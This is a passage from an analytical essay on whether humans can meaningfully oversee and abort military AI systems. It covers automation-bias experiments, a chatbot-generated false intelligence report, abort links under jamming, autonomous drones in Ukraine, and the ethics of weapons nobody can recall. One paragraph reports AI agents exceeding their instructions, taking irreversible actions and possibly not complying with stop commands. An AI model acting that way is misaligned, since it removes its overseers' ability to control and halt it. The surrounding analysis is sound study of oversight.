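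*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people's knowledge of AI affects how they respond to its advice. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked for seven or ten seconds and decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, half of which was wrong, and could change their answer. Among people with the least background in AI, the estimated chance of changing their answer after AI advice was 20%. It rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

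The curve is plausible, but switching is a rough measure of bias because it counts people who followed good advice as well as those who followed bad advice. Participants identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly on average, hardly better than tossing a coin, so most had little skill of their own to rely on. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### Whether soldiers differ from the public

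In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, but they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers controlled for task skill and knowledge of AI.

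Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and infer that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. They count anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it. They say they left out rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, but their total of 516 cadet rounds is almost exactly the number expected if all the easier rounds with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). If the total does include rounds with agreement, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer counts as averse to algorithms. The researchers accept that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer with this measure.

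Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The researchers built a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

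This is the largest of these studies of military personnel and the closest to real equipment, so it is serious evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever software recommends. But it compares trust in software with trust in a colleague, and soldiers can trust software less and still trust it too much. It also does not show how often participants would have caught a bad recommendation.

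Accounts from the war in Gaza also conflict. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified Hamas targets and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the problem was partly the commanders' orders, which experiments on individual bias would not detect.

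Working with a machine for months does not seem to make it more persuasive than a person. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command post. The cadets then chose, on a five-point scale, how to divide losses between soldiers and civilians. After written advice to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The cadets then received the opposite advice, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come simply from asking the question three times. Still, a supervisor whose view of a moral question shifts with the latest advice is a weak safeguard,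 whether the advice comes from a machine or a person.

Simulated tasks leave out the conditions that led to the Patriot crews' mistakes. Half of the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, whereas an armed force would only accept a system that was nearly always right, and its operators would learn to rely on it. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A 12-minute survey may therefore understate how much an operator would defer to the system at the end of a long, quiet shift. The survey also omits fear, orders from a superior and real deaths, and nobody knows in which direction those would change the results.

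### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts an incident that four sources described to CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air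 and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. One source said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying.

Schuler's account mentions no check of the chatbot's conclusion before the report went out. CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations follow different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI-produced information. Keating notes that it is also unclear what made the officials look again. A routine check or one suspicious person may have stopped the operation.

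Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, which may well be true of the analyst. The label fits the people who sent up the aircraft less well, because they were reading what looked like an ordinary report and may not have known that AI was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad officers who passed on conclusions without the uncertainty behind them. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

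Errors like this can happen without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. With no contradiction to notice, he authorised fire, and two of his own side were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged conflicts between sensors might have helped him, though he opposes letting it make the decision. The chatbot in the ship case may instead have hidden any disagreement between its sources by merging them into one confident answer.

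Rechecking the evidence worked this time partly because preparing to board a ship takes long enough to allow it. A Patriot crew, by contrast, had a few minutes at most.

### Rare mistakes and needless stops

Even an alert and fairly skilled supervisor will wrongly stop the machine many times if it is usually right. The number of targets can be large. Keating reports that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI command software, made it possible for US forces to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

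Suppose a system plans 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and a supervisor stops 70% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. The second column shows a better system that plans only two wrong actions. The figures for both systems are invented.

| Per 1,000 planned actions (invented) | 20 are wrong | 2 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | 14 | 1.4 |
| Wrong actions missed | 6 | 0.6 |
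| Right actions stopped needlessly | 49 | 49.9 |
| Share of stops that were justified | 22% | 3% |

In the first column, the supervisor prevents 14 mistakes, but more than three in four stops are needless. With the better system, almost all the stops are needless. A supervisor who hears after each stop that the machine was right will probably start to hesitate, and a commander who looks only at the record of stops may conclude that the supervisor is the problem. If the supervisor then demands stronger evidence, they might stop only 1% of the correct actions, but also only 40% of the wrong ones. In the first column, that would mean about 10 needless stops and 12 mistakes that go through.

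Whether the supervision is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. Let *h* be the harm done by a wrong action and *c* the harm done by stopping a right one. In the first column, supervision does more good than harm if

14 × *h* > 49 × *c*, or *h* > 3.5 × *c*

In the second column, *h* has to be about 36 times *c*. An attack that might hit a school can easily meet that condition if stopping it only means waiting an hour for a better look. In missile defence the condition may not be met, because a needless stop could let through a warhead that kills thousands. The case for a human veto can therefore weaken as a machine improves, but only if somebody knows that it makes two mistakes per thousand rather than 20.

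Rare errors also add up. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion. If the system had misclassified one observation in a million, crews would still have seen a few friendly aircraft labelled as targets.

### How many systems one person can watch

The supervisor above looked at every action, but armed forces want automation partly so that fewer people can do more, which leaves less attention for each decision. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. With the same number of reviewers, the time to review each target would shrink more than 180-fold.

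Fan-out is the number of machines one person can handle. Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with the machine.

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can manage alone for 60 seconds and each check takes 15 seconds, the fan-out is (60 + 15)/15, or five. The operator checks the first drone, spends 60 seconds on the other four, and returns just as the first needs attention again.

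Five drones is an upper limit. If the operator needs another 10 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, the interaction time rises to 25 seconds and the fan-out falls to 85/25, or 3.4, so the operator can handle only three drones. The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If all five need it at once, the last one waits a minute.

More seriously, neglect time normally describes routine work. A person can catch a mistaken attack only between the first sign of the mistake and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. If that sign is visible for 10 seconds, an operator who cycles through five drones, spending 15 seconds on each, will be looking at the right one during some part of those 10 seconds in only one case in three (25/75).

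### Training, interfaces and forced delay

After the Patriot shootdowns, Army researchers recommended more effective control by operators and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is the acceptance that the system is sometimes wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer and was still shorter than researchers recommend for such a complex job.

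The West Point results are consistent with training being helpful, but they do not prove it, because the academy also selects its cadets. Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still being tested, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Trained people may therefore make good use of accurate information about a system's reliability when they are given it.

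Armed forces have to keep training operators in manual skills after a system arrives, because switching it off does not restore those skills. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the errors did not decline with practice. Military operators could likewise keep making a faulty classifier's errors after their force withdraws it.

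Interfaces can help by showing people the evidence behind a recommendation. In the Israeli study, soldiers given more detail no longer preferred human sources, and the researchers say the detail led to more thoughtful evaluations. It also made soldiers more willing to approve strikes the software recommended, which helps only if the software is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, while the best designs got people to verify the output themselves. In the ship case, such a design would have marked the passages AI had written and linked the claim about the cargo to the manifest.

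Software can do some of the checking too. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, probably because of outdated data. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed its Maven system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That could catch old data, but it also gives the officer one more automated check to rely on.

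Forced delay makes people think before they can accept the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the participants were planning healthy meals, a task very different from combat. Holbrook and colleagues' own results suggest that deciding first is not enough. Every volunteer committed to an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A delay would probably have to include something useful to do, such as consulting a second sensor.

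Keeping the launchers on standby in 2003 was a forced delay as well, but it failed because the order that ended the delay also fired the missile. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The crews launched no more Patriots in that campaign, but by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to stop either. Hawley thinks asking for permission would often have taken too long.

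Delay also reduces the number of systems one person can supervise. Adding 15 seconds of required deliberation to the drone operator's 15-second check cuts the fan-out from five to three. Even an hour's delay matters little for a ship that is hours from port, but for a missile with a three-minute flight, every second of deliberation leaves less time for a stop command to reach the weapon and take effect.

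## Can a stop command reach the system and take effect?

After a person decides to stop a weapon, the control station has to send the command, and the weapon has to receive it, verify that it is genuine and carry it out. The weapon, or what is left of it, then has to come down somewhere harmless. In the earlier bus example, an operator who sees families boarding and presses "abort" at once has done what the law requires, but the munition will still hit the bus if the command fails to reach it.

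### Seconds and metres

Suppose the munition is 600 metres from the bus and flying at 30 metres a second when the families come into view. It will arrive in 20 seconds.

| Step (invented times) | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Software or a colleague alerts the operator | 4 |
| The operator judges whether to stop the attack | 8 |
| The operator finds and presses the control | 3 |
| The command reaches the munition and its computer responds | 2 |
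| Total | 17 |

The stop takes effect three seconds before impact, when the munition is 90 metres from the bus. A munition twice as fast would reach the bus in 10 seconds, so the stop would come seven seconds late. Its operator would need the alert while the munition was still more than a kilometre away (17 seconds × 60 metres per second = 1,020 metres), and at that distance a camera may not show the difference between families and soldiers.

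The radio delay is a small part of the total. A command relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and down, plus some processing time. Even an instant link would not save the bus from the faster munition. Removing the eight seconds of judgement would save it with one second to spare, but the stop command would then be sent without human judgement.

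The weapon also needs time to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about the pull of gravity, it can move at most about 45 metres off course in three seconds (½ × 10 × 3²), but only 5 metres in one second. At 5 metres the blast would still reach the passengers, so an abort in the last second or so is nearly useless even if the radio works perfectly. Disarming the fuse may be quicker than turning, but a heavy munition can kill people without exploding.

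### Turning a weapon away in flight

US aircrews can steer some weapons away from their targets after release, a practice they call "shift cold", according to an article on Just Security, a website about national security law. A laser-guided bomb or missile steers towards a target that someone marks with a laser from an aircraft or the ground. That person can divert the weapon by moving the laser to another place. Crews usually cannot divert bombs guided by satellite navigation, because the crew programs the point of impact before release.

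On 9 September 2015 an uncrewed coalition aircraft released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria. A motorcycle carrying civilians then approached the checkpoint, and the aircraft's remote crew steered the weapon into an empty field, according to the US Department of Defense account in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*.

That crew had an empty field nearby and enough time to use it. Flight times range from under 30 seconds to over a minute, according to Just Security, and the crew needs clear live video, which clouds or a poor connection can spoil. Someone with the right authority also has to weigh the value of the target against the risk at the new point of impact. A Hellfire missile often carries a warhead of under 20 pounds, so it can turn faster than a 2,000-pound bomb and does not have to land as far away. Planners can choose a safe spot in advance if they have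 time, but they often lack that time when a target appears suddenly, and a town may have no safe spot.

The American doctrine manual on close air support calls an abort after launch "a procedure of last resort" and tells staff not to present it to decision makers as a way to reduce collateral damage. The same rule is sensible for autonomous weapons, because a commander who approves a doubtful strike on the grounds that somebody can still call it off is relying on an option that may not exist when needed.

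Loitering munitions can give operators more time to call off an attack because they circle before striking. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) studied 24 types and found that manufacturers advertise most of them with a two-way data link and an "abort" or "wave-off" function. One is the American Switchblade, which Ukraine has used against Russian forces. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) repeats the maker's claim that operators can abort a Switchblade 600 mission "at any time" and then attack the same target or another one. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* says they can abort until "within seconds of impact", which is more plausible because a munition can turn very little in its last second. Neither claim comes from a test under jamming, and Bode and Watts warn that public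 sources cannot establish how good human control is in real operations.

Munitions from the same manufacturer can differ greatly in who can stop them. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes several made by Israel Aerospace Industries. The Harpy can search for enemy radar signals for nine hours and dive on one without immediate supervision. If the enemy's crew switches off the radar, the Harpy breaks off its attack and goes back to circling, but the force that launched this "fire and forget" weapon may have no way to stop it. The Harop has a camera and a data link, and its maker says the operator can abort an attack. The Mini Harpy can work either way, so whether its operators can stop it depends on the mode they choose.

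### Jamming, silence and false commands

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the transmitter closer to the munition has an advantage. If the operator is 20 kilometres from the munition, an enemy jammer is 1 kilometre from it, and both transmit with the same power and similar antennas, the jammer's signal is 400 times (20²) as strong at the munition.

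Frequency hopping reduces this advantage. The operator's radio and the munition switch channels rapidly in a sequence the enemy does not know, so the jammer has to spread its power across all the channels. With 100 channels, the jamming would be only four times as strong as the operator's signal on each. If the link needs the operator's signal to be at least as strong as the jamming, it would work until the munition came within about 2 kilometres of the jammer. These numbers are invented, but jamming generally gets stronger as the munition nears the jammer. Defenders put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link is most likely to fail on the final approach, when the camera is close enough to reveal a mistake.

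AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition* (2024) lists a frequency-hopping link with 256-bit encryption. Encryption helps a weapon distinguish a genuine command from a fake, though it does not defeat jamming. Without a way to check commands, an enemy who learned the signal could wave off every munition, or perhaps redirect one. But if one unit hands a munition over to another that has the wrong key, a strict check will also reject a genuine abort command.

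A force sometimes gives up the link on purpose because an enemy can locate and attack a transmitter. A munition that does not transmit could still receive a stop command if it has an antenna. The operator would have no video and no confirmation that the command arrived, but could still send it after a scout's warning or news of a ceasefire. Damage at either end can also prevent a stop command from working. A shell fragment may destroy the munition's antenna, or a strike on the control station may leave nobody to send the command.

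### What happens when the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does if it loses contact. It can carry on with the attack, circle until the link returns, fly home, crash in a chosen area or destroy itself. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, has a similar rule for when it cannot find its target. It can attack a second target or ditch in an area its operators have designated.

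US test ranges often have to stop a missile or drone that goes off course. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) covers the equipment for doing this, either by radio command or automatically. The receiver must process a valid "arm" command before it accepts "terminate", which guards against accidental termination. Termination must be irrevocable and must disable any propulsion that could carry the vehicle to a protected area. The debris must not endanger such an area even in the worst expected wind.

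Some of these systems also have a fail-safe for a lost link. When the monitoring signal disappears, a timer starts, and the system terminates the flight if the signal does not return before the timer runs out. A fall in battery voltage can trigger the same response.

In a missile test, range safety staff operate the termination controls, and the test team needs their approval to trigger a termination. On a battlefield, the operator who wants an attack to succeed may also be the person responsible for aborting it.

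The standard requires engineers to predict, with 95% confidence, that the system would fail no more than once in a thousand uses (a reliability of at least 0.999). To demonstrate this only by testing complete systems, they would need about 2,995 successes in a row, because a system that was 99.9% reliable would have a 5% chance of that many (0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The standard instead accepts compliance with its design rules, component tests and preflight checks. The rules require backups so that no single fault can disable the system. The 0.999 is a prediction about the equipment and does not include the chance that a person decides too late.

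Rules for rocket launches in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) used the same figure. That figure is not universal even in peacetime, since a notice in the Federal Register (2025) distinguishes "highly reliable" flight safety systems from those with "reduced reliability".

An army could not copy the test-range rules unchanged. The standard requires a command signal at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about 16 times that minimum, but an enemy jammer nearby could erase that margin. A range can also keep people out of the area where debris may fall, which an army attacking a town usually cannot do. Most importantly, if a weapon destroys itself whenever it loses its link, any enemy with a jammer can stop its attacks. Under the standard, a test team that uses such a fail-safe must accept the risk of losing a vehicle unnecessarily. The team can repeat the test,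 but soldiers who need the weapon to stop an advancing tank may not have time for a second attempt.

The standard also allows an onboard computer to end the flight if the vehicle breaches preset safety limits or behaves erratically, but replacing the radio command with such a system requires specific approval for each mission. Jamming the command link would not disable the onboard system, but interference with satellite navigation might. A munition with a similar system could ditch when it left its permitted area, but that would not protect the bus.

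### The drones in Zaporizhzhia

In Ukraine, designers on both sides have often chosen to let a drone continue its attack after it loses contact with its operator. Until recently, widely used drones with machine vision used it only at the end of an attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The operator chooses a target and the software locks on to it, so the drone can still hit it if the connection fails. The operator may therefore be unable to call off the attack in the last seconds.

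A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 appears to have gone further. A small winged Molniya drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and a 19-year-old student and two men died. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the station and that its debris killed them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting.

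Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it. They found cameras and a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer held terrain images for navigation and code that the investigators say showed what kinds of targets it had been trained to attack. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picks the exact target, for instance a propane tank.

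The findings come from one side in the war. The New York Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. How much the software chose is also debatable, because an operator who sends a drone to a petrol station has already made most of the decision. The missing antenna matters more for an override because, if the investigators are right about it, nobody could have sent the drone a stop command, no matter who or what picked the target.

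Such weapons have developed quickly. In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to AI in only two of the 24 munitions they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. The hardware is not hard to get. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia's computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

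Armed forces want onboard guidance most in places where radio does not work. An operator can fly a drone by hand and call it off when there is no jamming, but under heavy jamming the drone needs its own guidance to reach the target, and the jamming also blocks an abort command. An average figure for how often the abort function is available can hide this problem. Suppose a drone keeps its link on 90 of 100 flights and finishes the other 10 on its own. Its maker can truthfully say that the abort function is available on 90% of flights, even though it is unavailable on all 10 flights where the software is in charge.

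A munition with onboard guidance can still have an abort command. AeroVironment's *2025 Switchblade 600b2 Datasheet* (2025) advertises a munition that can detect and classify targets by itself and has a wave-off function, which lets the operator call off an attack as long as the link works. A drone that trails an optical fibre keeps its link under radio jamming, though the fibre limits its range and can snap. Designers could also make a drone break off its attack if it loses contact before a person has confirmed the target. That rule would have protected the people at the petrol station, provided the drone had a link. But an army at war is unlikely to adopt the rule voluntarily, because it would also protect any tank with a jammer beside it.

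### Which step is worth improving

The chance that an override works is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Chance of success | Overall chance if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices the mistake and decides in time | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The control station sends the command | 0.90 | 0.53 |
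| The weapon receives the command and accepts it as genuine | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The weapon carries it out and comes down safely | 0.95 | 0.50 |

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48

More than half of the mistaken attacks would go ahead, although even the weakest step succeeds seven times in ten. A perfect operator would help most, but none exists, so an armed force has to compare improvements it can make. If training raised the first figure from 0.70 to 0.75, the overall chance of stopping a mistaken attack would rise to 0.51. A better radio that raised the third figure from 0.80 to 0.95 would bring it to 0.57. If the equipment on the ground and in the weapon each reached the test-range figure of 0.999, the overall chance would be just under 0.70, and almost all the remaining failures would be human.

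If heavy jamming cuts the third figure to 0.10, the overall chance drops to 0.06, and even a perfect operator would raise it only to 0.09. More training or a clearer screen would therefore help little. The force would need a link that survives the jamming or a safer rule for what the weapon does when the link is lost. Otherwise, it would have to keep the weapon away from civilians.

Testing each step separately in good conditions would probably overestimate the chance that a stop command works, because one problem can affect several steps. Jamming that blocks the command may also cut the video, so the operator never sees the system's mistake. A slow decision also leaves less time for the later steps.

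### Swarms and software that copies itself

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. The drones in Zaporizhzhia flew as a group, but since none of them transmitted, they were probably not coordinating by radio.

A stop command has to reach every drone in a swarm to stop the whole swarm. If each drone has an independent 95% chance of receiving the command, the chance that all six drones in a small swarm receive it is 74% (0.95⁶). For a swarm of 50, the chance is 8%. Having drones pass the command to their neighbours would improve these odds, unless jamming blocked communication across the whole group.

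Designers also want a swarm to keep working when it loses members, so its software may give a missing drone's target to another drone. If an operator aborts one drone's attack on the bus and the software treats that drone as lost, it could send a second drone to the same bus. The stop command therefore has to cancel the attack on that target for the whole swarm, and any drone that was out of contact must receive the cancellation before it attacks.

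Software that copies itself is harder to stop, because copies that miss the command can multiply. Suppose a tool that spreads like the malware NotPetya has a built-in abort, and the stop command reaches 990 of its 1,000 copies. The other ten are on computers that were switched off or disconnected. If their number later doubles every day, there will be 1,280 copies after a week, more than before the stop command. A 99% success rate would therefore not be enough to contain the tool, although it would be excellent for a missile.

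A safer design would make each copy delete itself unless it regularly received a fresh, signed permission to continue, so a copy that lost contact would stop. But the enemy could disable the tool by blocking the signal, as with a drone that ditches when it loses its link. Someone who captured a copy could also remove the check and release the altered version, which the original owner could no longer stop.

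Stopping the software does not undo what it has done. Deleted hospital records stay deleted, and a tool that stops halfway through changing a power station's settings might leave the station in a more dangerous state than if it had finished. The software's designers need to work out which steps it can safely abandon and which it must complete or reverse before stopping.

With AI agents, the software itself may also fail to comply with a stop command. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, and warns that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A stop that depends on the agent's cooperation is therefore not enough. On its own network, an armed force can cut the agent's connections and revoke its passwords from outside the agent. It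 usually lacks that control on an enemy's network, where an offensive agent would operate.

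## May a weapon be used if nobody can call it back?

When no stop command can reach a weapon, the decision to launch it is the last chance to prevent a mistaken attack. Military ethicists disagree about whether one careful decision at launch is enough. Taddeo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their principle of meaningful human control "does not admit fire and forget uses of AI". The principle does not cover combat, but the paper's requirements get stricter as uses get closer to combat, so anyone who accepts the ban for a cyber tool has reason to consider it for a missile.

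Armed forces use "fire and forget" more narrowly than Taddeo and colleagues, who objected to starting an AI system and leaving it unsupervised. The American think tank CNAS (2021) counts fire-and-forget munitions among the weapons that complete an attack on their own after a person fires them. That person may have chosen the exact target and may still be watching.

### The argument for the strict view

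Taddeo and colleagues' paper contains most of the argument, which can be reconstructed in six steps.

1. An AI system's behaviour depends as much on what it encounters in use as on its design and training, and a slight change in its inputs can make it perform much worse.
2. Military settings change quickly, and designers cannot anticipate every situation.
3. So nobody can foresee everything the system will do once it is running.
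4. Whoever starts the system must nonetheless limit the harm it might do.
5. Only someone who is watching and can intervene is able to limit harm that nobody foresaw.
6. So nobody should start an AI system and leave it unsupervised.

The fifth step is the weakest, because people can limit harm without foreseeing it. A torpedo that runs out of fuel after ten minutes in an empty sea cannot hit anything beyond its range, however strangely it behaves. The minimum level of control that Taddeo and colleagues set does not fix this weakness. Anything below that level may not count as control, but it does not follow that every uncontrolled use is too dangerous.

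### Shells, torpedoes and homing missiles

Armed forces had weapons that nobody could recall long before they had AI. Gunners cannot call back a shell, and in 1943 an American torpedo, the Mark 24, steered itself towards the sound of German submarines. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* gives newer examples, including thousands of air-to-air missiles and the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that Ukraine has used against Russia. These weapons are lawful if people use them lawfully. Justifying a special ban for AI therefore requires a relevant difference between AI weapons and these ones, and there are three candidates.

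One consideration is the time between the decision to use a weapon and its effect. Suppose a shell flies for 40 seconds, a loitering weapon searches for 30 minutes, and civilians turn up near the target at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that they arrive is about 0.6% during the shell's flight and about 22% during the search (1 − e^(−30/120)). But a long delay doesn't distinguish AI weapons from others. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) points out that most modern weapons leave some gap between decision and impact. A naval mine with a simple fuse can wait for months, while an interceptor guided by AI may reach its target in seconds.

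A weapon that steers itself during that gap may even come closer to what its user wanted. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a hypothetical arrow that corrects its own flight. The archer no longer controls the arrow, but it still follows the archer's intent, and the comparison works because the archer picked the target.

Another possible difference is that the user may not know the target at launch. A soldier who fires a Javelin has seen the tank, but someone who launches a searching weapon knows only what kind of object it will attack. An article on the ICRC's blog (2023) links autonomous targeting in loitering munitions to significant uncertainty about when and where force will be used.

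The political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, replies that a soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't know who will die either. He considers a machine's "micro-choice" of one enemy combatant over another morally no different. His argument is convincing for combatants but less so for nearby civilians, because a mortar crew can check the one place where the shell should land, while the user of a searching weapon has to consider every place it might strike. This too depends on how the weapon is used, since a weapon can search for radar signals without any AI, and an army can send an AI-guided missile to a single building.

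Unforeseen behaviour comes closest to distinguishing AI weapons from other weapons. Miller notes that weapons that can learn are less predictable than others, and that some may think this rules out meaningful human control of lethal ones. Leveringhaus worries that a robot might see one child throw a rock and "learn" that children in general are threats. But a weapon does not have to learn in the field. If its maker stops the software from changing before launch, testing reveals more about how the weapon will behave, though an unusual input may still produce a strange result.

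Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe predictability as a spectrum and doubt that any real weapon is completely predictable or completely unpredictable. They would weigh unpredictability along with other risks, so a highly unpredictable component that can do almost no harm might be acceptable.

These differences make each other worse. Unpredictable software has far more chances to do something unexpected when it searches a town for an hour than when it guides a missile for ten seconds to a tank in plain view. Cyber tools often combine all three problems, and fuel does not limit how long they run. Taddeo and colleagues may therefore be right about cyber operations, even if a ban on every AI weapon that nobody can recall would go too far.

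### Whether the attacker took enough care

In the 2022 paper *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo linked the unpredictability of these weapons to an attacker's duties. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) cites the paper for the concern that unpredictable features make using such weapons inherently indiscriminate, but argues against that view.

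The just war philosopher Michael Walzer added a condition of "due care" to the doctrine of double effect. Attackers may cause civilian deaths as a side effect only after taking care to avoid them. According to *Violence re-directed*, Walzer thought that leaders too often accepted such deaths as justified by the protection of their own forces. According to McMahan, the dominant view in the just war tradition is that combatants must, up to a point, accept a greater risk to themselves rather than impose a smaller one on civilians. Philosophers disagree about where that point lies. In *Collateral Damage and the Principle of Due Care*, Schwenkenbecher argues that collateral damage is permissible only if attackers meet high standards of care.

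The argument applies to autonomous weapons roughly as follows. A careful attacker estimates whom the weapon might hurt, compares it with the alternatives and reduces the risk where possible. The attacker can't do any of this if nobody can predict what the weapon will do, so the attack is careless even if it happens to hurt no civilians.

Due care also applies to the decision whether to keep a radio link. An army that gives up the link so that the enemy cannot locate its operators protects its own people but puts civilians at more risk. On the dominant view, soldiers would have to accept some danger of being located to keep the ability to abort an attack.

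Wood, a military ethicist at the Hamburg University of Technology, replies that the principle of distinction applies to attacks, not to weapons. He imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside, next to an office building with a few dozen workers. The target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the command centre. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must if the bomb is the only alternative.

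This is a strong reply to anyone who would ban a weapon merely because it makes mistakes. But Wood's attacker knows roughly how many mistakes the drone will make, which is exactly what proponents of the due-care argument doubt. Suppose the drone normally kills four civilians but has a chance *p* of straying into the office and killing 40 more. If there are ten civilians in the command centre, the drone causes fewer expected deaths than the bomb only if

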